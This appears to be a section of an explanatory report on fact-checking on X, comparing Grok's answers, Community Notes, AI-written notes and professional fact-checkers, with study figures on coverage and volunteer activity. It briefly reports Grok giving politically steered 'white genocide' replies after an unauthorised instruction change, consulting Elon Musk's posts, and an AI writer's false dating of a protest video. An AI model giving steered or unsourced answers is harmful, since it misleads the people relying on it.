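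X gave notes confirming a post ratings-based statuses until March 2022, when it paused the statuses because raters often said the post didn't need a note. It restored every status except Helpful later that year. The ratings from 2022 don't support X's reason very well. Raters objected that the post didn't need a note in 11.2% of their "Not Helpful" ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for notes that called a post misleading. X says it plans to make Helpful status available to confirming notes eventually.

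Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming 1,557 of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Raters marked those notes "Helpful" more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% against 50.0%).

Dropping the rule would help less than these numbers suggest. About a fifth of the posts with any note had one displayed. If the same share of the 1,557 posts with a confirming note had one displayed, roughly 330 more posts would have a displayed note, and coverage would rise from 3.3% to about 4.4%. Most posts that Grok judged true had no note at all. X would also have to make sure that confirming notes didn't lend support to posts that are accurate but misleading in context. Wack and Warren suggest testing for this first.

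Coverage is thin for false posts too:

| | Posts Grok judged true | Posts Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Had a note calling the post misleading | 10.0% | 25.4% |
| Had such a note on display | 1.6% | 7.0% |

Notes on political posts are especially likely to fail at the rating stage. Contributors wrote notes on political posts almost as often as on health posts (20.2% and 21.7%), but only 2.7% of political posts had a note on display, compared with 4.7% of health posts. Raters who usually disagree probably find it harder to agree about politics.

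Professional fact-checkers have no such rule, but only about 8% of their verdicts in Wack and Warren's data were "true", and that share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. When Grok correctly tells someone that a post is true, neither fact-checkers nor Community Notes would usually have done so.

### Did Grok drive volunteers away?

Grok could be reducing the checking that people do. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou looked for this effect in a working paper that Indicator describes. They projected forward the trend in Community Notes activity from the three months before X built Grok into its threads in March 2025, to estimate what would have happened without Grok. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly.

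The result depends heavily on the projection. Suppose contributors write 100 notes a day in the first month, 110 in the second and 120 in the third. A straight line predicts 130, 140 and 150 for the next three months. If contributors keep writing 120 a day, the method will show a growing shortfall even though nobody has stopped writing. Conversely, if activity was already falling before the launch, the line will slope down and hide some of the loss. Three months is also a short period for estimating a trend, and this one included President Trump's return to office, which gave people on X more than usual to argue about.

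Other changes may also have contributed to the decline that Zhou and Hou measured. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, ten months before anyone could tag Grok in a thread. Indicator reported in October 2025 that roughly 90% of notes never appear, and contributors whose notes never appear may lose interest. In May 2025, during the three months Zhou and Hou studied, an outage also interrupted the display of notes. Contributors who couldn't see any notes on posts had less reason to write or rate them.

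Renault and colleagues saw the same drop in notes. They suspect that AI is replacing Community Notes more than supplementing them, but they say their data can't establish the cause.

Bobek and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. After controlling for each post's topic and popularity, they found no link between questions to Grok and either displayed notes or note requests. In one version of the analysis, posts that drew more questions were very slightly more likely to have a written note. Only 4.9% of the 69,157 posts they examined had received any note.

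But this analysis only compares posts published after Grok's launch with one another, so it could easily miss a general decline in notes. For example, 10% of heated posts and 2% of quiet ones might have received a note before the launch, and Grok might then have halved both figures, to 5% and 1%. Heated posts, which also attract the most questions to Grok, would still be five times as likely to have a note, so a researcher who looked only at the later period couldn't tell that half of the notes had disappeared. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Grok influences how many corrections people write.

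Zhou and Hou's study is therefore the more relevant one, though it is not conclusive. The fall in note requests is the easiest finding to attribute to Grok, since someone who can get an answer in a minute has little reason to request a note that may never appear. It is less obvious why an experienced contributor would stop writing notes because other people were asking a chatbot. A better test might use the times when demand is high and X limits Grok to paying subscribers. If Grok replaces Community Notes, people without a subscription should request more notes at those times.

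### Notes written by AI

The question has become harder to answer since September 2025 because AI programs now write notes too. According to Indicator, they wrote about 11% of displayed notes that December and 18% in early January, and eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator described the people behind the AI accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers, but X runs the most productive accounts. X's Community Writer, which uses several accounts, wrote 52% of displayed notes in June, and DiResta found in October that X operated all six dominant AI writers.

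The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after X began letting AI write them. Miller and colleagues, who run the programme, describe the AI notes as an addition to what people write. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one.

Their own figures suggest that people's output fell somewhat. For every 100 notes on display before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer wrote 52% of the 186, everyone else wrote:

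186 × 0.48 = 89

Some of those 89 notes came from other AI programs, so people wrote fewer than 89, where they had once written all 100. This estimate is rough because the 52% is from June and the 86% from September. It also doesn't show why people wrote fewer notes. The Community Writer usually writes the first note, and a volunteer who finds a good one already there may see no point in adding another. Or the volunteers may have been leaving anyway.

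People who rate notes seem to like AI-written ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) describe an AI note writer that they built and ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all marked the AI notes helpful more often than the human ones, with the smallest difference on the right. The advantage was large for health claims and conspiracy theories, and close to zero for posts about AI-generated content.

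Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so they usually started later, and later notes collect fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). The algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. These measures reflect what raters find helpful, and raters can approve of a note that is wrong.

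Writing notes faster with AI hasn't shortened the wait for ratings much. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street, found that AI and human notes both took about six hours to get a verdict. To save raters' time, Miller's team has the Community Writer delete a note when the first few ratings suggest that it will fail. The program produced more than half of the displayed notes but used only 22% of all ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's trial of Collaborative Notes, which AI drafts and then revises in response to ratings and suggestions.

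All of these systems still need volunteers to rate the notes, and Zhou and Hou found that ratings, among other things, fell. If people stop rating notes because Grok has already answered their question, few notes will appear, no matter how many AI writers propose.

AI writers have not solved the problem of disputed political claims either. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no displayed note for 93.1% of the false claims about the midterms that it examined on X. AI writers had been writing notes for more than a year by then.

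Requiring human approval can stop errors in AI-written notes, though not always completely. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of a large protest in Boston, and an AI program proposed a note saying that the video, which was new, dated from 2017. The note never got the approval it needed, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it and later deleted the post, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Grok gave the same wrong date and took two days to change its answer. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* suggests that Grok may rely too much on Community Notes. If so, the two systems can share a mistake, and a user who sees both might take one as confirmation of the other.

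### Professional fact-checkers

When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025, fact-checkers lost a way to reach readers and the income Meta had paid them for checking posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta replaced the programme with its own version of Community Notes, and TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), who interviewed 29 fact-checkers about this shift, warn that the language models companies use to expand such systems can invent facts and may lack specialist knowledge.

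Community Notes relies partly on the professional fact-checkers it is replacing. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes often build on professional fact-checks, particularly when a false claim has circulated before. A volunteer with little time can link to PolitiFact's article on Tylenol but is unlikely to interview six experts.

It is harder to tell whether chatbots are taking readers away from fact-checkers. X publishes every note and rating, but few fact-checking sites publish their visitor numbers. Some loss seems likely, because so few people open the links under an AI answer. At the 1% click rate Pew recorded for AI summaries, a fact-check used in 1,000 summaries would lead perhaps ten readers to open a source, and some of them would choose another site. The fact-checker would have informed many more people than that, but couldn't demonstrate it to advertisers or donors.

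Morgan Wack's research gives a rough idea of how much worse chatbots would get if there were fewer fact-checkers. Models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Suppose the whole difference is due to the fact-checks. If fact-checkers cover half of all false stories, models will reject about 84% of them:

0.5 × 93 + 0.5 × 76 = 84.5

If they cover only a quarter, the figure falls to about 80%. Halving the number of fact-checks would then lower the figure by about four percentage points, a real but limited loss. The loss could be smaller, because fact-checkers tend to choose stories that other journalists also cover, and the models could use that coverage instead. It could be larger for new rumours and faked pictures, where a fact-check may be the only good source.

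Fact-checkers can also offer their own chatbots. One like Rappler's draws only on the newsroom's archive, so a journalist vouches for the facts it uses. But it can't help much with anything the newsroom hasn't covered, and many people turn to Grok because nobody has checked the post they're reading.

### Who can change a verdict, and who would notice

Members of the International Fact-Checking Network commit to publishing their sources, their methods and a policy for correcting errors. A reader who disagrees with a verdict can follow the sources and complain to a named editor. Grok's replies give readers much less evidence to check. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of them named or linked to a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

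Readers also depend on the company to control who can change the bot's instructions. After Grok's "white genocide" replies about South Africa in May 2025, xAI said an unauthorised change had directed the bot to give a particular response on a political topic, which broke the company's internal policies. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

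Publishing the instructions lets outsiders check them for directions on what Grok should say about South Africa. But they have to trust that the published version is the one in use, and they can learn little from it about how the company trained the model. Two months after xAI made these promises, an outsider discovered that Grok was consulting Elon Musk's posts.

Community Notes is much more open to inspection. Anyone can download the notes, ratings and scoring code, which is how Wack and Warren found the exact setting that blocks confirming notes. X has also published the Community Writer's code and prompts. X makes the rules and now writes most of the notes that people see, but it can't display one of its own notes unless the raters approve it.

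Raters can also abuse their power. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post by an account called Shadow of Ezra. The note reached Helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to vote it down, and about a day later the note lost its status. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty other similar appeals from Shadow of Ezra and one other channel. The algorithm gives little weight to one-sided support for a note, but that doesn't necessarily protect a note from organised opposition.

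When a fact-checker corrects an article or a displayed Community Note changes, everyone who opens it afterwards sees the new version. Grok can give a better answer to the next person who asks, but its earlier replies usually stay posted, and the people who read them aren't told about the correction. Fixing its answers about the airport video from the war between Israel and Iran would mean correcting about a hundred separate replies.
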